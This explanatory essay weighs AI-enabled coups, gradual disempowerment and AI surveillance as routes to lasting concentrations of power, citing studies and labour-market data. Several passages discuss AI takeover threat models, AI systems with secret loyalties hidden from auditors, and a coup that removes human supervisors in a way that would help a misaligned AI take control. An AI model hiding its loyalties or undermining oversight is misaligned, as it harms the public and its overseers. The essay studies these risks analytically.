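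The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI does what the people controlling it intend. To find how much these routes add to the overall risk, the 23% has to be multiplied by the probability that both assumptions hold. If that probability were 50% (again an invented number), they would add about 12 percentage points. The estimate excludes worlds in which AI takes control for itself and those in which small groups rule through weaker AI.

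More than half of the risk in nonplus's estimate involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders come to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The main reason nonplus gives for not putting this higher is that the company's own government can watch the company's power grow and is strong enough to intervene.

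The ranking can be explained by what each actor lacks. An established autocrat already commands the police and the army and doesn't need a coup at home, so the obstacle is the AI industries of the democracies. An elected president lawfully commands the armed forces but usually doesn't own any frontier AI, while a company has the AI but no army. A president and a company working together have both. The company's own figure is kept down by the expectation that the government would stop it, and the partnership removes that obstacle. The partners still face the legislature, the courts, the other AI companies and their distrust of each other, since either might prefer to rule alone once they have taken control.

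The coup report gives a reason to wonder whether the 8% figure for companies is too low. A government can stop a company that it sees becoming too powerful, but a secret loyalty is meant to be hidden from the government. The low figure is reasonable if auditors will usually catch hidden loyalties, but it should be higher, perhaps by a lot, if a leading company could hide both its systems' loyalties and their abilities. The danger from executives relative to presidents therefore depends partly on how good the tools for inspecting AI models become.

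To get these numbers, nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a judgement into parts like this can expose inconsistencies, but it doesn't add information that the parts lack, and nonplus describes the ranges around the figures as wide. The ordering of the routes, with its stated reasons, is more useful than the 23%, because it is easier to check whether governments have the means to stop AI companies than to check a gut feeling.

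### Coups and AI takeover side by side

Davidson, who had studied the speed of AI progress before turning to coups, according to AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), thinks this danger comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. Forethought's summary lays the two out in parallel:

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
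| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

The two views share much of their argument. Both assume that superhuman AI could overpower a state, so doubting this is a reason to dismiss both, and it is hard to accept it for takeover but not for coups. The views differ over where the ambition to seize power comes from. The takeover view requires that training will produce an AI with large ambitions that nobody intended, and the evidence on that is still indirect, whereas we already know that ambitious people exist. But we also know who these people are and can watch them, they have rivals who want the same thing, and there are laws against what they would be doing.

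Remedies for an AI takeover and for a human coup can conflict. Training AI to obey its operators more reliably makes a takeover less likely but a coup easier. Training it to refuse orders it judges illegal protects against a coup, but produces AI that sometimes defies the people in charge, which people who fear a takeover want to avoid. Other measures help with both. An auditor who looks for hidden loyalties to a chief executive may also find hidden goals of the AI's own. A reader commenting on Forethought's summary pointed out that an attempted coup would also make an AI takeover easier. A plotter has to put AI in charge of weapons and remove human supervisors, and both steps would help a misaligned AI take control.

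### Whether concentrated power is bad in itself

Davidson has argued that a person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI doing so. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, however, holds that power derived from AI does harm only when somebody exercises it to disempower others. A company could, for example, hold most of the world's AI and use it to cure diseases. One might go further and argue that a small group of decent people could end arms races, or quickly reach agreements that have eluded the world's governments for decades.

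Concentrating power has mixed effects on the values that shape the future. *The value of moral diversity* points out that when fewer people hold power, they will probably hold fewer value systems, and that moral diversity has costs as well as benefits. One benefit is moral trade, in which people with different values each give way on what matters less to them. If one faction cares most about animals and another about preserving wilderness, they can strike a bargain that both prefer to a fight. Diversity also plausibly improves moral reflection, because people who disagree find each other's mistakes. A ruler with nobody to bargain with loses both benefits, though the loss might not matter much if the ruler's values were excellent.

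Someone who takes over a country with secretly loyal robots is unlikely to turn out to be a good ruler, because they are not a random member of the public. *AI-enabled power grabs*, from 80,000 Hours, warns that events might come to depend on the whims of people who happened to have dictatorial ambitions. Even a ruler who began with good intentions would be under no pressure to keep them. Davidson and colleagues note that a coup leader could replace every human supporter with AI, including the closest allies, leaving nobody around the leader who could object.

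The distinction between having power and exercising it also protects a country less if its soldiers are machines that obey one person. A country with human soldiers can wait until a leader does something terrible, because some of the soldiers will then refuse to obey. With obedient machines, it has to act before the leader does anything wrong, based on what the leader could do. Restraining anyone on that basis is uncomfortable, and some of the people restrained would have meant no harm. Davidson and colleagues think that even the powerful could agree to such restraints now, while none of the presidents, generals and executives who might one day try to seize power can be sure of being the one who succeeds.

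## The view that people gradually lose their leverage over institutions

A government could come to have little need of its people even if nobody plots to seize power and every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen through decisions that each make sense to the person making them. For example, a firm might automate its accounts because a competitor has, a ministry might hand its casework to AI to clear a backlog, and a lonely man might turn to an AI companion because he finds it more patient than his neighbours.

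On this view, institutions serve people partly because people openly steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Kulveit and colleagues think the need may matter more. A government that depends on literate taxpayers and healthy recruits has a reason to build schools and hospitals, whatever its leaders think of democracy. The effect of this need is hard to appreciate because no society has ever been without it.

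Institutions' need for people has never guaranteed decent treatment, and the paper acknowledges that people have committed genocide under institutions that depended on them. But this need does limit how badly a regime can treat people, because one that fails to meet basic human needs eventually collapses. If AI did the people's work, that limit would disappear. People's open methods of controlling institutions would weaken too, since a strike achieves nothing when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

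### What each institution would stop needing

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to paying for labour. People can buy what they want mainly because somebody wants their work. Earlier machines took over narrow jobs such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move into more complex ones. AI might be better than people at the complex jobs as well.

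Firms would have several reasons to prefer AI to human workers. They can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also owe human staff a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, none of which they owe an AI. Expectations can also start the shift to AI early. If students think AI will soon do all translation, fewer of them will train as translators, and firms that can't find translators will have another reason to use AI.

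Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through shares or government payments, but they have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Relative disempowerment could easily be mistaken for success, since GDP and household incomes would both be rising.

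Owning property protects people less than it seems to. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, gave the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings likewise went from absolute rulers to figureheads. These examples support only the milder outcome, because the aristocrats still had enough to eat after they lost control of the country, and they lost it to other people rather than to AI.

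In the argument about culture, ideas spread from person to person, and a belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out with them. This limits how harmful a successful ideology can be. AI systems can now write and pass on ideas themselves. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then get other companies' models to adopt the same personality. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

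The claim that people could lose control of culture is the hardest part of the argument to test because culture shapes what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues admit. People who had lost control of it might report that they liked the result.

The argument about the state draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who held that rulers extended rights because they needed soldiers, taxes and workers. AI could provide the revenue, do much of the policing and apply the law. Life under such a state might be pleasant, with less crime, less petty corruption and faster public services. Elections would continue, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Citizens who wanted to object would need an AI to explain the answers they got.

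### How the losses reinforce one another

Governments can keep companies in check by regulating them, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can just as easily work against people. They give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. Solving the problem in one institution can also move it to another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, their living standards depend on the state continuing to act in their interest.

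Taxation shows how such a loop might run. Take a country that taxes all income at 30%, with invented figures for national income before and after AI takes over most work:

| Source | Income before | Tax before | Income after | Tax after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 18 | 20 | 6 |
| AI profits | 5 | 1.5 | 150 | 45 |
| Other profits | 35 | 10.5 | 30 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 200 | 60 |

Automation has moved income from labour to capital, and wages have fallen from 60% of total income to 10%. Government revenue has doubled as a result, and three-quarters of it comes from AI.

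The government's reasons to listen to workers have weakened, however. If every worker refused to pay tax, it would now lose 10% of its revenue, compared with 60% before automation. If it also pays out 40 in support to households, they receive 34 more than they contribute, and the government gains leverage over them because it can cut them off.

Suppose voters want a law that would protect human jobs but halve AI profits. If nothing replaced the lost profits, the law would have cost the treasury 2.5% of its revenue before automation and would cost 37.5% afterwards. Even a finance minister who wants to protect jobs has to replace that money, and will be tempted to let automation continue, which makes the same law more expensive next time.

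The argument is weakest where it links taxes to representation. Pensioners in many democracies receive far more from the state than they pay, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and that people still count the votes and enforce the result. They also argue only that the state would lose less by taking rights away, which makes their removal more likely but not certain.

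### Oil states as a preview

The main evidence for that link comes from rentier states, which fund themselves from sources such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. People who pay no tax tend to participate less in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal.

The comparison with oil states understates the danger in two respects. A ruler funded by AI might not need the soldiers, clerks and police that an oil-funded ruler still needs. AI would also replace workers throughout the economy, whereas oil only makes the state less dependent on taxing them.

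In other respects it overstates the danger. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. The rich democracies would likewise already have courts, parties and a free press when their AI revenue arrived, which many oil monarchies lacked when they found oil. Oil states also usually own their oil, while the profits from AI would go first to private companies that can lobby the government or threaten to move abroad. The government would then depend on a few firms instead of on voters.

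Most countries have no leading AI company to tax. If foreign AI did their citizens' work, these countries would lose tax revenue from wages and gain little in return. Their governments would still rely on their people for money, but the people would have less income to tax.

### Four kinds of power to lose

Kulveit and colleagues count the army and police as part of the state. The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, separates military power from political power, and adds economic and ideological power to make four. Applied to the argument about AI, the four kinds look like this:

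| Source of power | What people can withhold | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological | Belief, attention, the work of passing on ideas | AI systems that write and spread ideas, often to other AI systems |
| Economic | Labour and spending | AI workers, and AI-run firms that trade with one another |
| Military | Service, or obedience to a particular order | Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance |
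| Political | Taxes, compliance, the work of running the state | Tax on AI profits, and AI officials |

Distinguishing the army from the state matters because people could lose the four kinds of leverage at different times. In a coup with obedient AI, they lose military power first. The gradual route more plausibly starts with the loss of economic power, while soldiers are still human and have unemployed brothers and sisters. As long as that is true, a government that neglected the unemployed would be taking a serious risk.

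### What the 2026 jobs data show

The tax loop starts with income moving from labour to capital, and employment studies come closest to testing whether this has begun. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could do their tasks.

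They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and it rose by about 4% even in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

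Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and did not cut base pay. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause.

Whether AI is the cause is still unsettled. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, consider the attribution to AI flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their own findings descriptive. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when the study accounts for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which counts against the popular alternative explanation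 that higher rates caused it.

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. It also found that fewer contracts were ending and that firms using AI intensively had total staff numbers similar to those of other firms. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts the fall in junior hiring in office jobs at 28%, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss for people aged 21 to 29 at 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

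MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a November 2026 Statistics Canada study found little to connect the drop in youth hiring in Canada with AI. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier Statistics Canada article, *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026), lists other forces on the country's labour market, including the pandemic, population growth from immigration and trade tensions with the United States. Any of these makes it harder to identify an effect of AI.

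Firms' expectations are mixed. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 French firms surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026 expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. But Banque de France (2026), a May analysis of euro-area firms, found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more heavily tended to expect faster employment growth. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

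The first link therefore has weak support at best. Jobs are also distinct from income, since wages could shrink as a share of national income while everyone stayed employed, or hold up while young people struggled to start their careers. The hiring data better fit the point about training, because the experienced staff who might check an AI's work in 2045 would need to be hired as beginners now.

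### Handing over decisions on purpose

People might also hand decisions to AI deliberately, because they think it would make better ones. Axios reported on 25 November 2026 that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI then said that humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

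Amodei responded in Newsweek, denying support for surrendering human free will and calling the suggestion "absurd". Amodei said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction makes sense for cars, since the passenger still chooses where to go. It is weaker for governments, because much of governing consists of tasks such as assessing benefit claims, drafting regulations and advising judges on sentences. A country could delegate thousands of these tasks to AI, each with good reason, without ever voting on whether AI should govern. The label matters less than whether people can still overrule the decisions and take the work back, and whether they still know enough to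 see a reason to do so.

A supporter of handover could reply that people already defer to experts they don't understand, and that rejecting better decisions also harms people. This is a good argument for delegating decisions, but not for making the delegation permanent. If the AI does govern better, people who keep the power to dismiss it will have little reason to do so.

### The objection that people would fight back

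Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences published the fullest critique of these scenarios in August 2026. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that they treat technology as the main driver of history and people as onlookers. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues describe plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process down.

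Public reaction could be a source of such feedback, because people act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. A false rumour that a bank is failing, for example, can cause a run that makes it fail. Similarly, if enough people conclude that AI is taking their jobs, they may act long before economists agree. France shows some sign of this. DG Trésor cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of people thought AI put jobs at risk, although DG Trésor could not establish AI's overall effect on jobs in its own review.

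Beliefs like these can lead to organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI, other protesters went on hunger strike, and some people have tried to sabotage models by poisoning their training data. Jedlička expects workers who lose jobs to AI to organise better than the machine-breakers did, since many of these workers are skilled professionals. People whose livelihoods depend on AI might form an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists", and the conflict between the two groups could become central to politics.

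Feelings about AI could also divide people. Someone who grew up with an affectionate AI companion might campaign to protect such systems, while someone else might find the same companion controlling and rebel against it. Psychologists call the second response reactance, an urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened.

Countries would not all follow the same path either. Jedlička notes that the European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections, that the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI, and that the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. These differences make it hard to accept Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

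Jedlička proposes that society could reach a breaking point before the technology does. In this "social singularity", people respond so strongly to the expected arrival of superhuman AI that they redirect or stop its development, so predicting disempowerment would help to prevent it.

Some of this criticism is unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic institutions, and they think it is still possible to intervene. Their best reply is that every limit on AI gives up some of its benefits, so companies have a reason to evade it, and a country that imposes it may fall behind one that does not. The strongest economies might then be those where people had the least influence. A slower country would stay independent only if it could defend itself or persuade its rivals to slow down as well.

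They also argue that automated surveillance and policing could break up protests before they grew large enough to matter. Jedlička's historical examples do little to rule this out, since the machine-breakers failed to stop mechanization. Jedlička concedes this and adds that a government that suppresses a revolt may emerge stronger. Jedlička also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt.

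The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Resistance works best while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. The payroll data are not very encouraging for Jedlička, because graduates whom firms quietly stop recruiting are harder to organize than workers who are dismissed together. The graduates are scattered, and each may blame their own application rather than see a shared grievance. However, graduates without prospects have started many political movements.

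### Which loss people could not reverse

A large loss of influence can still be temporary. Kulveit and colleagues call the final outcome "effectively irreversible", but say that more research is needed to identify the thresholds beyond which people could not recover.

Losing expertise seems more likely than losing income to make people's loss of leverage irreversible. Voters with no income can still tax those who have one, provided that officials and police carry out the law. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes institutions that keep moving their analysts from long-term planning to the latest crisis and leave the remaining work to AI. Once human capacity falls below some critical level, rebuilding it means spending money on people who will be slower and worse than the AI for years. No sensible institution would do that, so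 Sahoo regards the loss as irreversible.

But as with a railway gauge, the obstacle to reversing this is cost. Universities could train a new generation of officials in a decade or two if a government paid them to. A frightening failure of the AI systems might persuade voters that the training was worth the money. Sahoo himself recommends constitutionally protected budgets to preserve such expertise.

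The loss becomes much harder to undo when people can no longer compel anyone to pay for the rebuilding. As long as the economy needs them, they can strike. If the economy no longer needs them but the army is still made up of people, soldiers can refuse to protect a government that ignores an election. If machines do both jobs, people are left with the vote, which works only if whoever controls the machines chooses to respect it. People lose the power to compel only with the last replacement, and they may not recognise it at the time, because the jobs that made the difference could disappear in an ordinary round of cuts.

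The public's loss of influence might not be permanent. Under the gradual account, competition stops any one country from bringing people back into its institutions, so the loss lasts only as long as the competition does. A treaty or one state's victory over the rest could end that competition. Whoever controlled the AI systems afterward could restore the public's influence, although the public would have no way to insist on it.

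## The view that AI makes existing governments impossible to remove

On this view, AI causes lock-in by weakening people's means of removing a government. A government in office already has the police, the budget and the legal authority, so it can stay in power without seizing anything, as long as nobody can make it leave.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that AI would free autocracies from depending on people willing to carry out their orders. He thinks this might even be the default outcome in China and in the autocracies that buy its surveillance technology.

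### How governments lose office

In *1984 finally has arrived*, Kling quotes a tally of the 44 authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017. Protests unseated 10 of them, and 19 lost power through elections, many of which followed mass protest campaigns.

A protest needs enough people to learn that others share their anger and to agree on a time and place. In the past, police could follow known agitators but not everyone. According to the investigative outlet The Insider, Chinese agencies used to collect more video and text than they could analyse, and AI now lets them merge separate databases and process the material as it arrives. Amodei imagines a much stronger system that reads everybody's messages and lists the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so. Police with such a list might prevent a march by visiting a few hundred likely organisers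 the week before.

Soldiers and officials can also bring a government down by refusing to carry out its orders. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, where staff and legislators barricaded the doors. The soldiers did not fire. In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, the law professor Tokson (2025) describes one who pointed his rifle at an opposition spokeswoman and backed down when she asked if he was ashamed of himself. Tokson argues that an automated force would have followed its orders, and that automation also removes the employees who might leak evidence of abuses. Automated forces are the least developed of the tools. Some police robots in China, for example, only follow a wanted person until human officers arrive.

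Elections remove a government only if voters can find out what it has done wrong. In September 2025, a live broadcast caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin chatting about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a WeChat user who joked about the conversation to a colleague. The message appeared on the user's computer but vanished from the phone, and the colleague never received it. China has no national election that could remove the Communist Party, but a government that did face one could filter news of a scandal in the same way.

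Amodei also worries that an AI companion could get to know someone over years and shape all their opinions. This is a guess about future systems. Amodei's evidence, that chatbots already have a powerful hold on some users, is about individuals and not whole electorates.

### What happened when Chinese police bought AI

The best evidence that surveillance AI reduces unrest comes from facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 incidents of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government procurement contracts. The incidents came from a database that extracts events from news reports, and about 28,000 of the contracts were between AI firms and the police or other security agencies.

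When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation is a measure of how much a quantity normally varies.

This makes it hard to measure AI's effect on unrest. If police buy the most AI where they expect unrest, a simple comparison could make it look as if AI causes it. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police own. They used 18 weather measures, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, to predict when each prefecture was likely to have unrest. They then checked whether conditions that favored unrest produced less of it where the police had already bought more AI.

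Where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, the right weather brought about a quarter fewer extra incidents. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools made no difference either, which counts against the explanation that modern, well-run prefectures are simply calmer. A year after buying AI, police forces were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs.

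The purchases improved the technology too. Within two years of winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression thus helped to fund innovation, which economists have usually expected autocracy to stifle. Beraja and colleagues suggest that autocracy and innovation could keep strengthening each other. They could not tell whether the boom in facial recognition came at the expense of other fields.

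The evidence that AI reduces unrest is suggestive but not overwhelming. In two of the four versions of the main analysis, the estimate meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. Although the weather was effectively random, the stock of AI was not, so something else about the prefectures that invested heavily might explain the difference. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. They measured whether police could prevent local unrest, not whether a regime could survive a national uprising.

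### The same features in democracies

Elected governments buy similar tools. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems:

- Flock, a network of licence-plate cameras in the United States
- the vans that British police use for live facial recognition
- SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud
- Lavender, which the Israeli army used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza
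- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system in the Chinese region of Xinjiang
- Sfera, which lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay with their faces

The study used audits, procurement notices, investigative reports and leaked material to trace each system through ten stages: the original idea, the public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state. It looked for features that support any of six characteristics of authoritarian rule.

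| Characteristic | What it means | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive capacity | The executive monopolises force | Lavender fed into lethal military systems despite an error rate of about 10% |
| Accountability erosion | Oversight weakens or disappears | Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services |
| Symbolic safeguards | Checks exist but do not constrain anyone | Police must log a reason for searching Flock's data, but often enter something vague |
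| Information control | The state monopolises or manipulates information, including by surveillance | IJOP combines medical, location and communications data on Uyghurs |
| Anticipatory repression | The state acts before any dissent occurs | Moscow police arrested past protesters ahead of major holidays |
| Boundary control | The state sets some groups apart | In tests, SlimmeCheck wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |

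Sania and colleagues found the enabling features in democracies and autocracies alike, in different combinations, though they had expected the features to vary with the type of regime. The systems also did not have to be very sophisticated. IJOP's cameras use advanced image recognition, but fairly simple rules determine whom the police detain.

The six cases make it plausible that an elected leader who decided never to leave would find some of the tools already installed, along with the legal exemptions for using them. They don't show that Amsterdam is governed like Xinjiang, because Sania and colleagues chose systems used for surveillance, policing or similar purposes and left the features that might restrain an authoritarian for later research. Six cases are also too few to show how common the problem is.

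### Crises that bring the powers in

People who would reject such tools in quiet times may accept them after an attack. Sania and colleagues found that a security crisis preceded three of the six systems (IJOP, Flock and Lavender). The spread of AI could itself cause crises, and a government could respond to each by asking for emergency powers.

AI may cause mass job losses. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* expects these to make civil society less able to resist, while *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) treats a growing number of redundant and disaffected citizens as a danger to authoritarian states. Both could be right if unrest became more frequent but less effective. The Chinese contracts suggest that the police might respond by buying more AI.

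Fast technological change would also leave less time to debate what the executive may do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if history had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier course. No legislature can hold hearings that quickly, so a president would have a reasonable case for standing authority to act alone.

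An international AI race also gives governments a reason to reject limits on their own use of AI, because any limit might help a rival. Amodei wants democracies to have AI strong enough to defeat autocracies, but admits that a democratic government could get around the safeguards that stop it from using that AI against its own people.

Lührmann and Rooney found that democracies erode more often under states of emergency, but their evidence comes from a period when emergencies were expensive. Soldiers need pay, food and rest, and finance ministries eventually want them withdrawn. Suppose 20,000 extra police cost $1 billion a year, and an AI system that replaces them costs $1 billion to install and $50 million a year to run. Once the system is in place, ending the emergency saves $50 million a year instead of $1 billion, so the government has little financial reason to end it.

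It is unclear whether AI saves this much. A Taiwanese defence institute estimated that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget. Law considers it an open question whether AI has reduced this spending, since human censors still judge the ambiguous cases. Beraja and colleagues found that police hiring fell, which is some evidence of savings, but they didn't measure the total cost.

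### Powers that ended and powers that stayed

Governments do sometimes give up surveillance powers. After the September 11 attacks, the US National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the programme in 2015, two years after the contractor Edward Snowden leaked evidence of it. Amsterdam dropped SlimmeCheck after a series of bias audits, and officials cited tests in which it had performed worse than the existing method. According to unconfirmed reports, the Israeli army has stopped using Lavender, partly because of international pressure. The other four systems that Sania and colleagues studied are still expanding.

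Moscow introduced Sfera to make paying for the metro easier, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Courts have offered little protection. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes the case of Nikolay Glukhin, whom Moscow police identified through the metro's cameras after a one-man demonstration in 2019. Glukhin won at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court.

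During the pandemic, a coloured health code on each person's phone in China determined whether they could travel or enter public places. In 2022, local officials in Henan reportedly turned people's codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about their frozen bank deposits. Protests against the lockdowns spread to many cities that November, and on 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. The protests had helped to force the government to retreat, even though people had no free vote. But the authorities could still find their critics, and they went on to detain some of the protesters.

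In Washington and Amsterdam, people outside each programme saw evidence against it, and elected officials acted on that evidence. AI makes both steps less reliable, because an automated agency has no employee who could leak evidence as Snowden did, and a government that doesn't fear losing an election can ignore an audit.

### Why watching everyone may not be enough

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that surveillance AI forces autocrats to choose between pursuing many innocent people and missing real threats. If a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats to the regime, it will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Police who pursue everyone on the list will make thousands of enemies, and if they make the system less sensitive, they will miss some of the ten. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two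 errors, as China did when it tightened its pandemic controls and then abruptly loosened them.

They also claim that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, which is too strong. A system that was wrong about only one person in 100,000 would flag about ten innocent people, and police can use a first alarm only to decide whom to investigate further. Better AI can't eliminate the trade-off, but it could make it small enough for a government to tolerate. Some governments already tolerate it. In Xinjiang, IJOP has treated signs as weak as a change in facial expression as grounds for suspicion, and the authorities have detained people en masse.

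Bad information may be harder to fix. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* describes an "authoritarian data problem" in which frightened people hide what they think, so the state collects less data that its AI can learn from. An earlier abstract of this work, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that censorship AI in China became less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. The protesters of November 2022 held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to search for. Newer language models may handle unfamiliar puns and coded phrases better, but they can't correct for false figures from local officials. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) points out that autocracies have far fewer open critics to catch such errors.

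Surveillance can also work well and still not prevent an uprising. Iran installed AI cameras to identify women who broke its dress code, but women kept breaking it. In January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence, including live fire and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. They take the uprising as evidence that the technology achieved little. But it also shows that a regime can survive the failure of its surveillance if its forces are willing to shoot, and a regime with autonomous weapons would not depend on that willingness.

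A ruler who can watch the public still has to worry about rivals within the regime. One reader of Kling's post suggested that autocrats would need to control certain engineers, not just the army and police as before. A security chief who can read everyone's messages, including the ruler's, is a danger to the ruler. Tokson expects pervasive surveillance to make coups harder to organise, but that assumes the people running it are loyal. Replacing them with AI only helps if the AI is loyal, and *Algorithmic A-Legality* points out that a state can't threaten a disobedient AI the way it threatens people.

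Economic failure is a slower danger. Law thinks that a weaker Chinese economy would make the censorship system harder to pay for, just when more people had reason to complain. But if AI made the country much richer, the government could afford both the censors and generous payments to the unemployed.

### Longer rule and permanent rule

Even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely lasted more than a few decades, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024). The article lists internal resistance, war and the death of the dictator as the usual causes of their fall, and describes permanent totalitarianism as possible but not the most likely future. Most of the evidence on surveillance AI concerns internal resistance, and the Chinese data cover only seven years.

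Kling's figures allow a rough estimate of how much difference that could make. If AI had prevented all 29 defeats by protest or election and changed nothing else, autocracies would have fallen at about a third of the actual rate. An autocracy that could have expected 25 years in power could then expect about 73, which for many of the people living under it would be the rest of their lives. But to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime would have to keep its total risk of falling to about 0.07% a year, a twentieth of the risk that this autocracy would still face.

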